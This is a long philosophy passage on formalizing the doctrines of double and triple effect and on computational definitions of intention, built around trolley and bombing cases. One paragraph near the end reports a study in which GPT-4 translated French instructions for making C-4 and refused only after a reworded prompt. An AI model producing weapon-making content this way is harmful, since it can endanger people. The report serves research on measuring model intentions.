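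### "Because" and "in order that"

Frances Kamm tried to keep most of double effect while still permitting the agent to divert the trolley onto the loop track. Her doctrine of triple effect distinguishes acting *in order that* a harm occur from acting *because* it will occur. The doctrine forbids acting in order that a harm occur, since that is intending the harm. Acting because the harm will occur does not count as intending it, even if the agent would not have acted without it.

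In her example, the hosts of a party want to have fun, but they won't hold it if they have to clean up alone. They expect their guests to feel indebted and help. They therefore hold the party *because* the guests will feel indebted, but not *in order to* make them feel indebted.

Kamm thinks the loop has the same structure. The agent turns the trolley to stop it from hitting the five from the front. This creates a new problem, since the trolley would then hit them from behind if the man were not there to stop it. So the agent turns the trolley because it will hit the man, not in order to hit him. The footbridge case has no such earlier step, since pushing the man does nothing for the five until the trolley hits him.

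This rules out the obvious test for intention of asking whether the agent would still have acted if the harm were not going to happen. The hosts would have cancelled the party if they had expected no help, yet on Kamm's view they did not intend the guests' feelings. Kamm instead uses three signs of intention from the philosopher Michael Bratman. People who intend something look for ways to bring it about, try another way if the first fails, and drop other intentions that conflict with it.

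Kamm argues that the agent in the loop need not do any of these. Suppose the turned trolley would jump over the man unless the agent gave it an extra push. An agent who meant to hit him would push it, but one who turned the trolley because it would hit him, without meaning to hit him, need not be willing to. This second agent could even turn the trolley and then try to get the man out of the way.

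Liao doubts that the party and the loop are alike, because having fun is a plausible goal for a party, but "preventing the trolley from hitting the five from the front" is a strange goal for a rescuer. A trolley coming from behind would kill the five just as surely, and perhaps sooner. Otsuka similarly argues that if the man were not on the track, turning the trolley would not lessen the threat to the five.

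Liao also thinks Kamm's signs of intention are too demanding. At a party, your mortal enemy asks you to pass a tray of nuts, not knowing that it contains some he is deathly allergic to. You hadn't been looking for a way to kill him, and you wouldn't try another way if he declined the nuts, but if you pass the tray in order to kill him, you plainly intend his death.

Even where the distinction is clear, it may not matter morally. Liao imagines a man who invites a very rich friend to an expensive restaurant because the friend will insist on paying. The man's aim is a pleasant evening, but he still seems to be taking advantage of his friend. Kamm herself raised several problems for triple effect and did not fully endorse it.

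### Standing on the track or placed there

Pereira and Saptawijaya encoded triple effect twice. The earlier version runs on ACORDA, which discards any scenario that contains an intentional killing. In this loop program, either a man is already standing on the loop or the loop is empty. The agent can watch or throw the switch, and if the loop is empty, he can also shove a man onto it after throwing the switch. The main rules are:

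- *The ending is "the men live, standing-hitting"* if *a man is standing on the loop* and *the trolley turns*.
- *The ending is "the men live, placing-hitting"* if *the agent has shoved a man onto the loop* and *the trolley turns*.
- *The ending is "five die"* if *the loop is empty*, *the trolley turns* and *the agent shoves nobody*.

The doctrine then needs one more rule, under which a killing is intentional if the ending is `placing_hitting`. ACORDA throws the switch if the man is already on the loop, but watches if the loop is empty.

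Pereira and Saptawijaya connect the difference between two versions of the loop case to ACORDA's inspection feature. If a man is already on the loop, inspecting the scenario is enough to find the obstacle that stops the trolley. If the loop is empty, ACORDA has to assume a further action, the shove, that puts an obstacle there. They treat the first case as acting because the harm will occur, and the second as acting in order that it occur.

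In ACORDA, each doctrine's rule works only with endings labelled for it. The double-effect rule checks for the label `i_kill`, which the loop program never uses, so applying that rule there would permit both throwing the switch and shoving the man onto the loop. Likewise, the footbridge program has no ending called `placing_hitting`, so the triple-effect rule would permit shoving John off the bridge, although Pereira and Saptawijaya say that both doctrines forbid it. To compare the two doctrines on the same case, a programmer has to relabel the endings as well as change the rule.

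### Did anyone push him?

The later version replaces the labels with counterfactuals. The loop program has three rules and a fact:

- *The five are safe* if *the trolley hits the man*.
- *The trolley hits the man* if *the trolley is on the side track* and *the man is on the side track*.
- *The trolley is on the side track* if *the agent diverts it*.
- *The man is on the side track*.

In a variant called Loop-Push, the side track starts out empty, and the last line becomes a rule, "*the man is on the side track* if *the agent pushes him*". Pereira and Saptawijaya then check two counterfactuals in each program:

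| | Loop | Loop-Push |
|---|---|---|
| "If the trolley had not hit the man, the five would not have been saved" | Valid | Valid |
| "If the agent had not pushed the man, the trolley would not have hit him" | Not valid | Valid |
| Verdict under double effect | Impermissible | Impermissible |
| Verdict under triple effect | Permissible | Impermissible |

Double effect uses only the first counterfactual, the usual test for means. Triple effect also treats the collision as a means in both cases, but it forbids the action only if the second counterfactual is valid too.

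The second counterfactual fails in the loop because the procedure first searches for an explanation of the observation that the agent pushed the man and the trolley hit him. Nobody pushed him, so it finds none and counts the counterfactual as not valid before intervening on anything. Any other action missing from the program, such as luring the man onto the track, would give the same result, so the modeller has to know which action to ask about.

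The test's verdict can depend on which event the modeller asks about, as a case that Derek Parfit sent to Otsuka shows. The loop is empty, but the turned trolley will hit a lever that drops someone from a bridge onto the track ahead, and hitting that person will stop the trolley. Parfit reported that Kamm thought the agent may turn the trolley here too. If the modeller asks about a push, the test also permits turning it, because there was no push. If the modeller asks about the fall, the counterfactual "if the person had not fallen, the trolley would not have hit them" is valid, and the test forbids turning the trolley.

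### A further action in place of a reason

Kamm's distinction concerns the agent's reasons, but both encodings instead test whether the agent did something extra to put the victim in harm's way. The two criteria can give different results, as they do for the terror bomber. He kills civilians in order to frighten the enemy, which triple effect and double effect both forbid. But the civilians already live in the city, and he did nothing to put them there. If we add "the civilians are in the city" to the terror bombing program as a fact, the deaths are still a means, but no further action explains why the bombs hit anyone. The reasoning that permits the loop then permits the terror bombing too.

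The substitute also leaves out differences between agents. Suppose the bystander with the grudge turns the trolley onto the loop in order to kill the man, while another bystander turns it only because it will hit him. Kamm's doctrine distinguishes the two, but the programs return the same verdict for both.

A defender could reply that an extra act is good evidence of a reason. Kamm says that anyone who gave the trolley the extra push would be doing so especially to hit the man, and the same goes for pushing a man onto an empty loop. This supports the verdict on Loop-Push, but it gives much less support to the verdict on the loop, because an agent who was willing to push may not have needed to. Kamm's case is about what the agent would be willing to do, whereas the programs evaluate only what the agent did.

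Kamm's case also differs from Loop-Push in that the agent pushes the trolley and the man is already on the track. A modeller who kept ACORDA's labels would have to call this `standing_hitting`, and would therefore permit an act in which Kamm thinks the agent clearly intends the collision.

The defender has a better option, which is to put more of Kamm's argument into the causal rules. The published loop program leaves out the threat from the front, so all that turning the trolley does for the five is lead to the collision. We could write instead:

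- *The trolley hits the five from the front* if *nobody turns it*.
- *The trolley hits the man* if *someone turns it* and *the man is on the loop*.
- *The trolley hits the five from behind* if *someone turns it* and *it does not hit the man*.
- *The five are safe* if *the trolley hits them from neither direction*.

Turning the trolley now removes one threat whether or not the man is there. A test could allow an action to use a harm only if the action would also remove some threat without that harm. This test would permit the loop and Parfit's case, but forbid the footbridge push and the terror bombing, which achieve nothing without the harm. It would also forbid Loop-Push, provided the computer judges the push separately from the switch.

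Those are Kamm's verdicts, but they depend on counting the front and the back of the trolley as two threats. Liao would count only one, "the trolley hits the five". If the model has a single variable for that threat, turning the trolley removes it only if the man is there, so the test forbids turning it in the loop case. The bystander with the grudge would still get the same verdict as anyone else.

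### Does the modal version include triple effect?

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's logic has an operator for intention, so it seems better able to express Kamm's distinction. They describe triple effect as allowing harm as a means "as long as the harm is not explicitly intended by the agent", and write that their version of double effect "subsumes" it through C4, which forbids the agent from using bad effects to obtain good ones. F4 formalizes C4. They didn't simulate the loop, but F4's result is easy to work out.

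Suppose P3 is on the loop and P1 and P2 are on the main track. If we delete P3 from the axioms, as F4 requires, the trolley still turns, but nothing stops it on the loop, so it comes back and kills P1 and P2. P3's death is therefore a means, and F4 forbids turning the trolley. The full definition gives the verdict of double effect, which Kamm wanted to avoid.

To permit the loop, we have to drop F4 and rely on F3b alone to assess the harm. F3b tests whether the axioms prove that the agent intends a bad effect. Any action that satisfies the full definition also satisfies the one without F4, so "subsumes" is correct if it means only this.

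But the shorter definition isn't Kamm's doctrine, because it also permits the footbridge push. In Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's simulations, the push differed from the switch only in failing F4, so a definition without F4 permits the agent to push P3.

Two other conditions could be made to forbid the push. F3b would forbid it if the modeller added an axiom that the agent who pushes P3 intends his death, but the modeller would then have decided the case by hand, as with ACORDA's labels. The push would fail F1 if pushing were graded as forbidden, but that wouldn't cover Drop Man, where the agent drops the victim from the bridge by throwing a switch.

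A more general repair is a rule that agents intend whatever they know to be a means to their goal. This rule forbids the push without mentioning pushing, but it also forbids diverting the trolley onto the loop, because P3's death is a means there too.

| Version | Switch | Loop | Push |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 to F4 | Permissible | Impermissible | Impermissible |
| Without F4 | Permissible | Permissible | Permissible |
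| Without F4, but agents intend every known means | Permissible | Impermissible | Impermissible |
| Without F4, with pushing graded as forbidden | Permissible | Permissible | Impermissible |
| Kamm's doctrine of triple effect | Permissible | Permissible | Impermissible |

To express Kamm's doctrine without having each case decided by hand, the logic would need a rule that gives the agent on the footbridge an intention that the agent at the loop lacks. Its existing rule derives intentions from duties, and both agents have the same duty, to save P1 and P2.

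## Can an agent's intentions be computed?

A causal model can show that a harm led to a good result, but not that anyone relied on the harm to produce that result. Suppose a tactical bomber destroys an arms factory to shorten a war, foreseeing that the bombs will also kill children in a nearby school. The enemy surrenders early, but only because of the children's deaths, which were not part of the bomber's plan. Roughley uses a case like this in *The Double Failure of 'Double Effect'* to choose between the two readings of "means" from the broken brake example.

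On the causal reading, the deaths were a means because they brought about the surrender, so the bombing was impermissible. Roughley finds this bizarre, since the same bombing would have been permissible if it had achieved nothing. On the other reading, a harm is a means only if the agent intends it as one. Roughley would then drop the condition on means, since it becomes a special case of the condition on intention.

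A modeller can avoid the bizarre verdict by writing down what the bomber believed instead of what happened. But this doesn't help with a bomber who knows the deaths will frighten the enemy and still flies the raid only because of the factory. He and a terror bomber could have the same beliefs about what the raid will cause. To distinguish them, we need to know why each chose the raid.

### Removing a reason

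One approach is to work out an agent's intentions from the agent's choices. Kleiman-Weiner, Gerstenberg and colleagues (2015), in *Inference of Intention and Permissibility in Moral Decision Making*, do this with influence diagrams, which are causal models with extra nodes for the agent's decisions and for utilities, the numbers that measure how much the agent wants each result. A policy σ makes a choice at every decision node. The agent follows the policy with the highest expected utility in the diagram ID:

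`σ* = argmax_σ EU(ID_σ)`

Here `argmax` picks whichever option makes the quantity after it largest. The next step finds the best outcome ζ that the agent can foresee from this policy, multiplying how good each outcome is by how likely it is:

`F = argmax_ζ U(ζ) × P(ζ | ID_σ*)`

The agent's intention I is then a set of nodes, with the values they have in F, that meets two conditions:

1. Removing the nodes in I changes the best policy, so `σ*_(ID without I) ≠ σ*`.
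2. No smaller set of those nodes would do the same.

In their switch case, saving five people is worth 5, the death of the man on the side track is worth −1, and throwing the switch has a small cost. If we remove the nodes for the man, throwing the switch is still the best policy, so his death is a side effect. If we remove the nodes for the five, the agent has no reason to throw the switch. The agent therefore intends to save them.

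This method can also handle the bystander with the grudge, provided that P3's death has a positive utility for him. He still has a reason to throw the switch if we remove only the rescue or only the death, but not if we remove both, so he intends both. In DCEC, somebody had to add his intention as an axiom.

### Hank and his brother

Observers often don't know what an agent wants, so the 2015 model starts with probabilities for various desires and uses Bayes' rule to update them based on the agent's actions. If Hank turns a trolley away from one stranger and toward two, one possible explanation is that he wants the two strangers dead.

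Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues tested the model on 100 people recruited online. Their stories covered 11 arrangements, with one, two or five strangers, or Hank's brother, on each track. In the data they report, Hank always threw the switch. Participants said whether this was permissible, whether he did it in order to kill the people on the side track, and whether he did it in order to save the people on the main track. They also used a slider to rate whether he valued all lives equally or only his loved ones.

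To predict permissibility, the model gives a weight of 0.8 to whether Hank seems to have intended harm and 0.2 to the difference between lives saved and lives lost. Its predictions correlated at 0.97 with people's average answers, and a version with three adjustable parameters instead of five reached 0.95. In both versions, an agent who puts loved ones first values a brother as much as 30 strangers.

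The fit is impressive, but the experiment didn't test the difference between a means and a side effect. All 11 arrangements used the ordinary switch, where nobody's death helps anyone else, and participants were judging whom Hank might hate or favour. For the loop track, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues relied on Mikhail's earlier finding that people approve less of throwing the switch there. Their model could explain this finding because, in the loop case, it treats the agent as intending the trolley to hit the man, though not to kill him. They didn't test the footbridge case.

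### Making a result certain

In *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner express the idea in causal models and change the test. They imagine that a result was certain to happen anyway, rather than removing it. If the agent would then have had no reason to act, the agent acted to bring about that result.

Let *a* be what the agent did, and let REF(*a*) be a reference set of alternatives to compare it with. When nothing is uncertain, the test for a set of effects O′ is

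`u(a) ≤ max u(a′, O′ ← O′_a), for a′ in REF(a)`

The left side is the utility of what the agent did. The right side is the utility of the best alternative, assuming the effects in O′ turn out exactly as they did under *a*. If the alternative is at least as good, O′ contains everything the agent was trying to achieve. O′ must also be minimal, meaning no smaller part of it passes the test. When the agent is uncertain, both sides become expected utilities.

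This identifies the variables the agent intends to affect, such as whether a patient lives. To intend a particular value, such as the patient's survival, the agent must also think it possible and prefer it to the other values that might result.

We can apply this definition to the switch and the push. Let P1's and P2's survival be worth 1 each, P3's death −1, and the effort of acting −0.1. Acting is then worth 0.9 in both cases. For each result, the table gives the value of *not* acting if that result were certain anyway. The agent intends the result if this value is at least 0.9.

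| Result that is certain anyway | Switch | Push, with the collision and the death as two events | Push, with the collision and the death as one event |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| P1 and P2 survive | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| The trolley hits P3 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| P3 dies | −1 | −1 | 1 |

In the switch case, the agent intends the rescue but not the collision or the death. In the footbridge case, he also intends the collision, because if the trolley were going to hit P3 anyway, he wouldn't need to push. He intends the death only if the model treats it and the collision as one event, so the verdict depends on how finely the modeller describes the harm.

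The definition covers both the goal and the steps toward it, which matches Foot's usage. But the intention that DCEC derives from a duty covers only the goal.

Requiring O′ to be minimal sometimes leaves out an obvious aim. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe a student who studies to get good grades, which will also get her a job. She values both, and either would be reason enough to study. Guaranteeing the grades guarantees the job, so the smallest set contains only the grades, and she doesn't count as intending to get a job. They can fix this by adding a variable for her sense of accomplishment at the grades, but the modeller has to notice the problem first.

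### When the harm is useful

We can also apply this definition to the bomber who knows that the deaths will frighten the enemy. Suppose he values destroying the factory at 10, the civilian deaths at −4, and flying the raid at −1. The table shows what happens as he places more value on the enemy's fear.

| Value of the fear he expects | Fly the raid | Stay home, factory destroyed anyway | Stay home, civilians dead anyway | Stay home, both anyway | Does he intend the deaths? |
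|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 10 | −4 | 6 | No |
| 2 | 7 | 10 | −2 | 8 | No |
| 8 | 13 | 10 | 4 | 14 | Yes |

The first row covers Roughley's bomber, who doesn't expect the deaths to help. In the second row, the bomber knows they will help a little, but destroying the factory is still his only reason for flying. In the third, removing the destruction of the factory from the raid's effects would not be enough to keep him at home, because he would still fly to frighten the enemy. The smallest set of effects whose removal would keep him at home includes the deaths, so he intends them.

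Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept a similar result in the trolley case. If the man on the side track is planning to blow up ten other people, their definition implies that an agent who pulls the lever intends to kill him as well as to save the five.

But the third row depends on assuming that the bomber always maximizes utility. A conscientious bomber might value the enemy's fear at 8 and still refuse to kill civilians for it. He would fly the raid while the factory was standing and stay home once somebody else had destroyed it. The doctrine tells people to behave this way, but the utilities in the table can't represent it. A modeller could give deaths a worse value when the bomber uses them as a means than when he causes them as a side effect, but then the input would already contain the distinction that the definition was supposed to compute.

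A test from legal theory gives a different answer. *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) quotes a definition under which agents intend an effect if they would consider the action a failure without it. If the bombs destroyed the factory and everyone nearby survived, even the bomber in the third row could call the raid a success. This test seems closer to what people mean by "aim", but applying it requires knowing what the agent would count as failure, which a list of utilities doesn't include.

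### Later corrections

The requirement that an intended result be the best available one causes problems when luck affects the result. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an algorithm that recommends videos and scores points when the user watches them. Sometimes the user falls asleep with the app running, which scores even more points, but the algorithm has no influence over whether this happens. On the 2018 definition, the algorithm intends the user to "watch" only by falling asleep, and doesn't intend the viewing that its recommendations produce.

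Their own definition drops this requirement and tests results in particular circumstances. Let π be the policy the agent follows, π̂ an alternative, Y a set of effects, and W the circumstances in which those effects are guaranteed. In slightly simplified notation, the main condition is

`E_π[U] ≤ E_π̂[U, with Y as it would be under π in the circumstances W]`

Y and W must again be minimal. Without uncertainty, the comparison is the same as before, so the results for the switch, the push and the three bombers don't change.

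Ward and colleagues also prove that if an agent intentionally causes a result, the agent's decision is an actual cause of it in the agent's own model of the world. It follows that nobody can intentionally cause a result that would happen whatever they did. This gives an odd answer for the overloaded boat, where the biggest passenger would have drowned anyway. Even if the crew hated him and threw him into the sea to watch him die, they wouldn't count as intentionally causing his death unless the model had separate outcomes for different ways of dying.

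A second version of their definition uses only behaviour. It takes an agent to have intended a result if the agent would adopt a different policy once the result was guaranteed:

`Γ(M) ≠ Γ(M with Y guaranteed in W)`

Here M is the environment and Γ gives the policy the agent adopts in each variant of M. Ward and colleagues prove that the two versions agree if the agent always finds the best policy and changes policy only when it gains by doing so. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) uses their account and calls it "behavioral rather than mentalistic".

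They apply the behavioural version to a program that plays CoinRun, a video game in which the coin is normally at the far end of the level. When researchers put the coin directly in front of the program, it ignored the coin and ran to the end, so it had never intended to get the coin. Another copy, trained with coins in many places, changed course to collect it.

Ward and colleagues also tested OpenAI's language model GPT-4. It told a user who might be having a heart attack to call for help, but when the user added that an ambulance was coming, it recommended aspirin instead. They take this change as evidence that GPT-4 had intended the user to seek help.

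Another test was harder to interpret. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added, "I already know how to make C-4." The extra sentence probably made GPT-4 recognize what the text was about, but the refusal could be misread as evidence that it had intended to teach the user how to make explosives and stopped because the user already knew. An intervention meant to guarantee one result can also change what the agent believes or wants, in which case the test no longer measures the agent's original intention.

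None of these definitions counts a side effect as intended, even when the agent foresees it with certainty, which suits the doctrine but not always the law. Ashton (2021), in *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent*, applies the 2018 definition to a plane owner who blows up his plane for the insurance. The payout is worth 100 to him and the deaths of everyone on board have a negative value, so under that definition he intends to collect the money but doesn't intend the deaths. But English law allows a jury to find that he intended to kill if the deaths were virtually certain and he knew it.

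Ashton therefore adds "oblique intent", which covers any side effect whose probability is above some threshold, either overall or given that the plan succeeds. The second option covers the deaths from a bomb with a 1.5% chance of exploding, since the owner can't collect unless everyone dies. An encoding of double effect can't use this broader notion to forbid harm, because the bystander at the switch would obliquely intend P3's death, which is certain once the trolley turns.

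*Towards Responsible AI* (2025) reports that intention still has no agreed formal definition, and that one well-known textbook calls the attempt to find one "the road to hell". *Hyperintensional Intention* (2025) describes logics with an operator for intention in which anyone who intends φ also intends whatever necessarily follows from φ. These logics therefore count some side effects as intended.

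### A million dollars and two cars

A definition based on choice needs the agent's utilities, beliefs and options, and each can change whether an outcome counts as intended. The utilities have to cover situations that could never happen. For example, Ashton asks whether the owner of the plane should have a utility of 100 for a payout without an explosion, and suspects that a modeller who answers yes may be putting causal information into the utilities.

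The choice of reference set, the list of options an action is compared with, can depend on moral opinions. In an example from Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, a man can save Tom and Jim, which would ruin his new shoes, save only George, or do nothing. If he saves George, he counts as intending to protect his shoes when the reference set includes saving Tom and Jim, but not when it contains only doing nothing. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner suggest including whatever society regards as the moral choice, but then the modeller must have a view about what that is before working out what the man intended.

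Govindarajulu and Bringsjord argue that intentions cannot always be derived from a utility function. They point out that winning a million dollars has a high utility for most people, but most rational people don't intend to win it because they know it is out of reach. They think an agent's intentions depend at least on utility and the perceived chance of success, and they consider how motivations turn into intentions an open question.

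This is a good argument against using utilities alone, but the definitions based on choice also use beliefs. On Ward's definition, somebody who can do nothing to win the money can't intentionally cause the win. Lottery tickets are a harder case, because a person who buys one for the prize passes the 2018 test for intending to win, even though Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner admit that "hopes" would be the more natural word. Requiring a high chance of success would fix this, but it would mean that an assassin who fires with very little chance of hitting the target didn't intend to kill.

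In Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's other example, two self-driving cars have the same utility function and options, but the second has learned to like killing dogs and intends to do so when it can. Each car has to hit either a person or a dog, and each hits the dog. The doctrine permits this for the first car and forbids it for the second.

The cars can have the same utilities when one of them likes killing dogs only if the numbers measure how good or bad a result is, as μ does in F2, rather than what each car wants, as *u* does in the definitions based on choice. The doctrine needs both measures. An encoding could use *u* to infer the agent's intentions and μ to decide which of the intended effects are bad. For the bystander with the grudge, P3's death would have a positive *u* and a negative μ, so F3b would fail without an added axiom about his intention.

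### The prime minister's question

Even a perfect method for computing intentions wouldn't help us judge whether an act is permissible if permissibility doesn't depend on intentions. Wołk (2025), in *Thomas M. Scanlon's Critique of the Doctrine of Double Effect*, quotes an example in which an air force commander asks the prime minister whether a planned raid is permissible. The raid would destroy a munitions plant and kill civilians, and the deaths would probably weaken public support for the war. Scanlon thinks it would be absurd for the prime minister to reply that the answer depends on whether the commander is aiming at the deaths or accepting them as a "beneficial" side effect. The consequences and what everyone has reason to expect are the same either way.

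Levine and colleagues note that people's moral judgments can change dramatically depending on whether an agent intended the good effects or the bad ones. Scanlon can accept this because he thinks intentions matter when we criticize the person who acted.

According to Wołk, Ralph Wedgwood, one of the doctrine's defenders, objects that Scanlon attacks an absolutist version of it and confuses intention with motivation, which also includes desires and emotions. Wołk agrees that Scanlon's criticism applies only to the absolutist version but thinks it succeeds against that version.

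FitzPatrick (2003), in *Acts, intentions, and moral permissibility*, argues that critics such as Thomson misunderstand the role of intention in the doctrine, and restates it using the distinction between types of act and particular acts. This suggests that the prime minister could ask whether destroying the plant, with the deaths as a side effect, is a permissible *type* of act. The answer wouldn't depend on the private feelings of whoever carried it out.

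If Scanlon is right, an encoding without an intention operator has an advantage, because it gives the prime minister the same answer whatever the commander intends. That answer may still be wrong, since the raid can fail a test for causes merely because the deaths would help to end the war. A better test for Scanlon's purposes would be whether the benefits that don't come through the deaths are enough to justify the raid. With the numbers used earlier, destroying the factory has a value of 10 and the deaths have a value of -4, so the raid would be permissible for all three bombers. An encoding with an intention operator could use the operator only for a separate judgment about the agent, and leave F3b out of the test for permissibility.

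If the defenders are right, the operator has to stay, but what it should apply to depends on the defence. FitzPatrick's approach seems to require attaching an intention to each type of act, so that the program evaluates "turn the trolley to save P1 and P2" and "turn the trolley to kill P3" separately. F3b instead takes a particular agent's intentions as given. A bystander with a grudge can't get rid of it by deciding to, and as long as he has it, F3b forbids him to throw the switch, even though P1 and P2 will die if he doesn't.

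## Does redescribing the harm change the verdict?

A modeller must describe the harm before testing whether it is a means, and the wording of that description can determine the result. Philosophers noticed this difficulty, known as the closeness problem, long before anyone programmed the doctrine.

Foot illustrated the problem of redescribing the harm with a party of cave explorers. A fat man is stuck in the mouth of the cave, floodwater is rising behind him, and the others have a stick of dynamite. They could argue that they didn't want to kill him, "only to blow him into small pieces", so his death would be a side effect. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart had raised the same point about craniotomy, in which a surgeon crushes a child's skull during labour to save the mother. The surgeon could call the child's death a side effect, because crushing the skull is what saves her.

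Foot replied that the crushing and the death are one event under two descriptions, or else two events that are "much too close" for the doctrine to separate. She admitted that the doctrine's defenders would find it hard to say how close two events must be to count as too close.

### Dead until the war ends

The philosopher Jonathan Bennett, in *Morality and Consequences*, applied the argument to the terror bomber. The bomber's plan requires the civilians' bodies to be "inoperative" only long enough for people to believe they are dead and for this to end the war. If the civilians somehow recovered afterwards, the plan would still have worked. The bomber can therefore say that he intends them to seem dead and merely foresees that they will be dead.

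Bennett reached this result from a question meant to reveal what each bomber intends: would he have been less likely to fly if he had believed that nobody would die? There are three ways to understand it:

1. Only that belief changes. The terror bomber still expects to lower morale and the tactical bomber still expects to destroy the factory, so both fly.
2. Every belief causally connected with it changes too. The tactical bomber thinks that any raid that destroys the factory must kill people, so he now expects the factory to survive. Both stay home.
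3. Only beliefs about the results of the deaths change too. The terror bomber stays home and the tactical bomber flies.

Only the third version separates them. An intervention in a causal model works the same way, since it changes one event and its effects. Programs that use interventions to identify means therefore face Bennett's difficulty too.

One objection is that no real bomber distinguishes between being dead and being dead until the surrender. Bennett discusses a similar suggestion from Gilbert Harman, that people can't intend one thing without another if they have never thought of the two separately. On this view, a bomber who had thought of the distinction, even briefly, would get a more lenient verdict than one who hadn't.

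Banning such fine distinctions would also rule out sensible ones. In another of Bennett's examples, a politician breaks up a trade union to prevent a strike in December, knowing that the union will never recover. It seems natural to say that he intends the union to be out of action for a month and only foresees that it will stay that way.

### The seeming-dead program

We can represent the bomber's excuse in Pereira and Saptawijaya's terror bombing program by adding a statement, `sem`, for "the civilians seem dead". In the revised program, the bombs cause both death and the appearance of death, but only the appearance causes terror.

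As before, the computer asserts `make_not(kic)` to remove the deaths. The table shows each rule before the intervention and whether its conclusion is true afterwards.

| Original rule | Conclusion after removing the deaths | New rule | Conclusion after removing the deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| `civ ← teb` | True | `civ ← teb` | True |
| `kic ← civ` | False | `kic ← civ` | False |
| None | | `sem ← civ` | True |
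| `ror ← kic` | False | `ror ← sem` | True |
| `ew ← ror` | False | `ew ← ror` | True |

In the new program, if the civilians are not killed, the bombs still hit the civilian target, so the civilians seem dead, the enemy feels terror, and the war ends. The counterfactual "if civilians had not been killed, the war would not have ended" is therefore not valid, and the terror bombing counts as permissible. It also passes the stricter "even if" test, because the computer can prove that the war would have ended anyway.

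More careful definitions of causation don't help. The NESS test and all three versions of Halpern and Pearl's definition handled the second raid by finding a causal route from the deaths to the victory, but there is no such route here.

A critic could replace `sem ← civ` with `sem ← kic`, so that the civilians seem dead because they are dead. *Plans and their Accomplishment* gives this reply to Bennett, arguing that the bomber has chosen to make people seem dead by killing them. With the new rule, the counterfactual is valid again and the raid is impermissible.

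Both versions fit any raid in which the bombs kill everyone they hit. They differ only in what would have happened if the bombs had hit people without killing them. Two modellers could therefore agree about every event in the war and get opposite verdicts from the same test, because one described those events in finer detail. *Plans and their Accomplishment* also concedes that its reply doesn't work against more sophisticated cases.

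### Removing the people instead

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's deletion test is much harder to evade by redescribing the harm. It removes every axiom that mentions the people harmed, which leaves no civilians who could seem dead. The enemy therefore feels no terror, the war continues, and the raid still violates F4.

Deleting the civilians from the model to see whether the terror remains can fail as a test if the bomber needs only an explosion. *Quinn on Double Effect* (Fischer, Ravizza and Copp 1993) discusses a case, credited to the philosopher David Lewis, in which the enemy's leaders see bombs exploding over a distant city and conclude that it has been destroyed. The explosion happens an instant before anyone below dies. If the axiom is that the leaders feel terror when bombs explode over the city, the terror remains after the civilians are deleted, and the raid passes the test.

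As with the push, renaming the harm can change the result. If the harm is `dead(civilians)`, the test deletes only axioms about the civilians. If it is `dead(population(city))`, the names to delete include the city itself, so the test also removes the explosion over the city, and F4 forbids the same raid.

The deletion test can also make the opposite error, classifying a side effect as a means. Suppose a dispatcher sends an ambulance driver along a damaged road to collect five people who will die without treatment. The driver gets them to hospital, but a jolt breaks her wrist on the way. Her injury does not help save the five. But if we delete every axiom that mentions her, nobody drives the ambulance and the five die, so the injury counts as a means to saving them.

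An injury *after* the rescue can also count as a means. Suppose the driver breaks her wrist in the hospital car park an hour later. F4 compares this harm with any good that holds at a later time, and the five are still alive the next day. Without the driver they would be dead by then, so her broken wrist counts as a means to their survival. The exception in DDE* for harm to oneself doesn't apply to the dispatcher, who isn't the person hurt.

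Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's example of the bat and the window shows where the trouble lies, since the blow and the breakage have the window in common. (So do the events in another of their examples, where someone throws a stone at a window.)

The test gives the right answer for the bat only because the blow broke the window. If the bat had scratched the glass and a stone had broken it a minute later, the test would give the wrong answer. Deleting the bat and the window would leave nothing for the stone to break, so the scratch would count as a means to the breakage.

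Pereira and Saptawijaya's counterfactual test correctly treats the driver's injury as a side effect, because the five would still have reached hospital if she hadn't been hurt. But combining the two tests doesn't fix the problem, because the counterfactual test permits both the seeming-dead raid and sending the driver, while the deletion test forbids both.

### Treating close effects as one

Pruss (2020) compares intentions to arrows and the forbidden act to a target. One way to deal with closeness is to broaden the arrows, so that an intention to do something near enough to killing still hits the target.

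In a program, the simplest version would be a list of pairs of events to treat as one. If the list pairs "the civilians die" with "the civilians seem dead", the seeming-dead program becomes equivalent to the original. The programmer would still have to decide which pairs belong on the list.

Certainty is too broad a criterion, for the same reason that oblique intent was: it would forbid throwing the switch.

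Another suggestion is that the two acts are the same, as when crushing the child's skull *is* killing the child. Bennett answers that a man can intend to pull a trigger without intending to kill his wife, even if his pulling the trigger was his killing her. DCEC is built to preserve this distinction, so, as in the knife example, it would block the inference from "the surgeon intends to crush the skull" to "the surgeon intends to kill the child."

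A modeller could still write the list by hand, but the list might forbid acts that the doctrine's defenders want to permit. McMahan (1994), in *Revising the Doctrine of Double Effect*, describes someone whose only defence against a lethal attack is to fire a flame-thrower at close range. Followers of Aquinas say the defender may intend to disable the attacker while foreseeing his death. If killing the civilians is too close to making them seem dead, killing the attacker is presumably too close to disabling him.

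*Byproducts, Side-Effects, and the Law of War* argues instead that agents often intend a whole causal process, including its particular ingredients. A program could store the process and count every ingredient as intended. The modeller would first have to separate ingredients from byproducts, because the tactical bomber also starts a process in which bombs explode and people die, and the program would otherwise count those deaths as intended.

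Not everyone thinks the doctrine needs a rule about closeness. Stuchlik (2021) argues in *The Closeness Problem* that philosophers have exaggerated the difficulty. *Will the Real Closeness Problem Please Stand Up?* combines two existing versions of the objection into a dilemma and argues that it remains unsolved.

### Quinn's direct agency

Warren Quinn (1989), in *Actions, intentions, and consequences*, accepts even a very narrow description of the bomber's intentions and instead changes what the doctrine forbids. His test is whether the agent deliberately involves people in something because their involvement serves the agent's purpose, and whether they are harmed as a result. Quinn calls this *direct* agency and objects to it because the agent presumes that the victims are available for his purposes.

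A program could classify an action as harmful direct agency toward a person P if there is some event X such that:

1. X involves P.
2. X is a means to the goal.
3. X leads to P's being harmed.

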